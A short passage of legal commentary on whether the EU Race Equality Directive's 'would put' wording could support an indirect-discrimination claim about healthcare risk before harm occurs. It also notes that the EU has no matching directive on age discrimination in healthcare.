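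A claim about race may be easier to make under European law. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare and prohibits neutral practices that "would put" people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless there is good justification. The words "would put" might cover a greater risk before any attack occurs, but no court appears to have decided this. The EU has no equivalent directive on age discrimination in healthcare, so a claim about a gap between children and adults would depend on national law.
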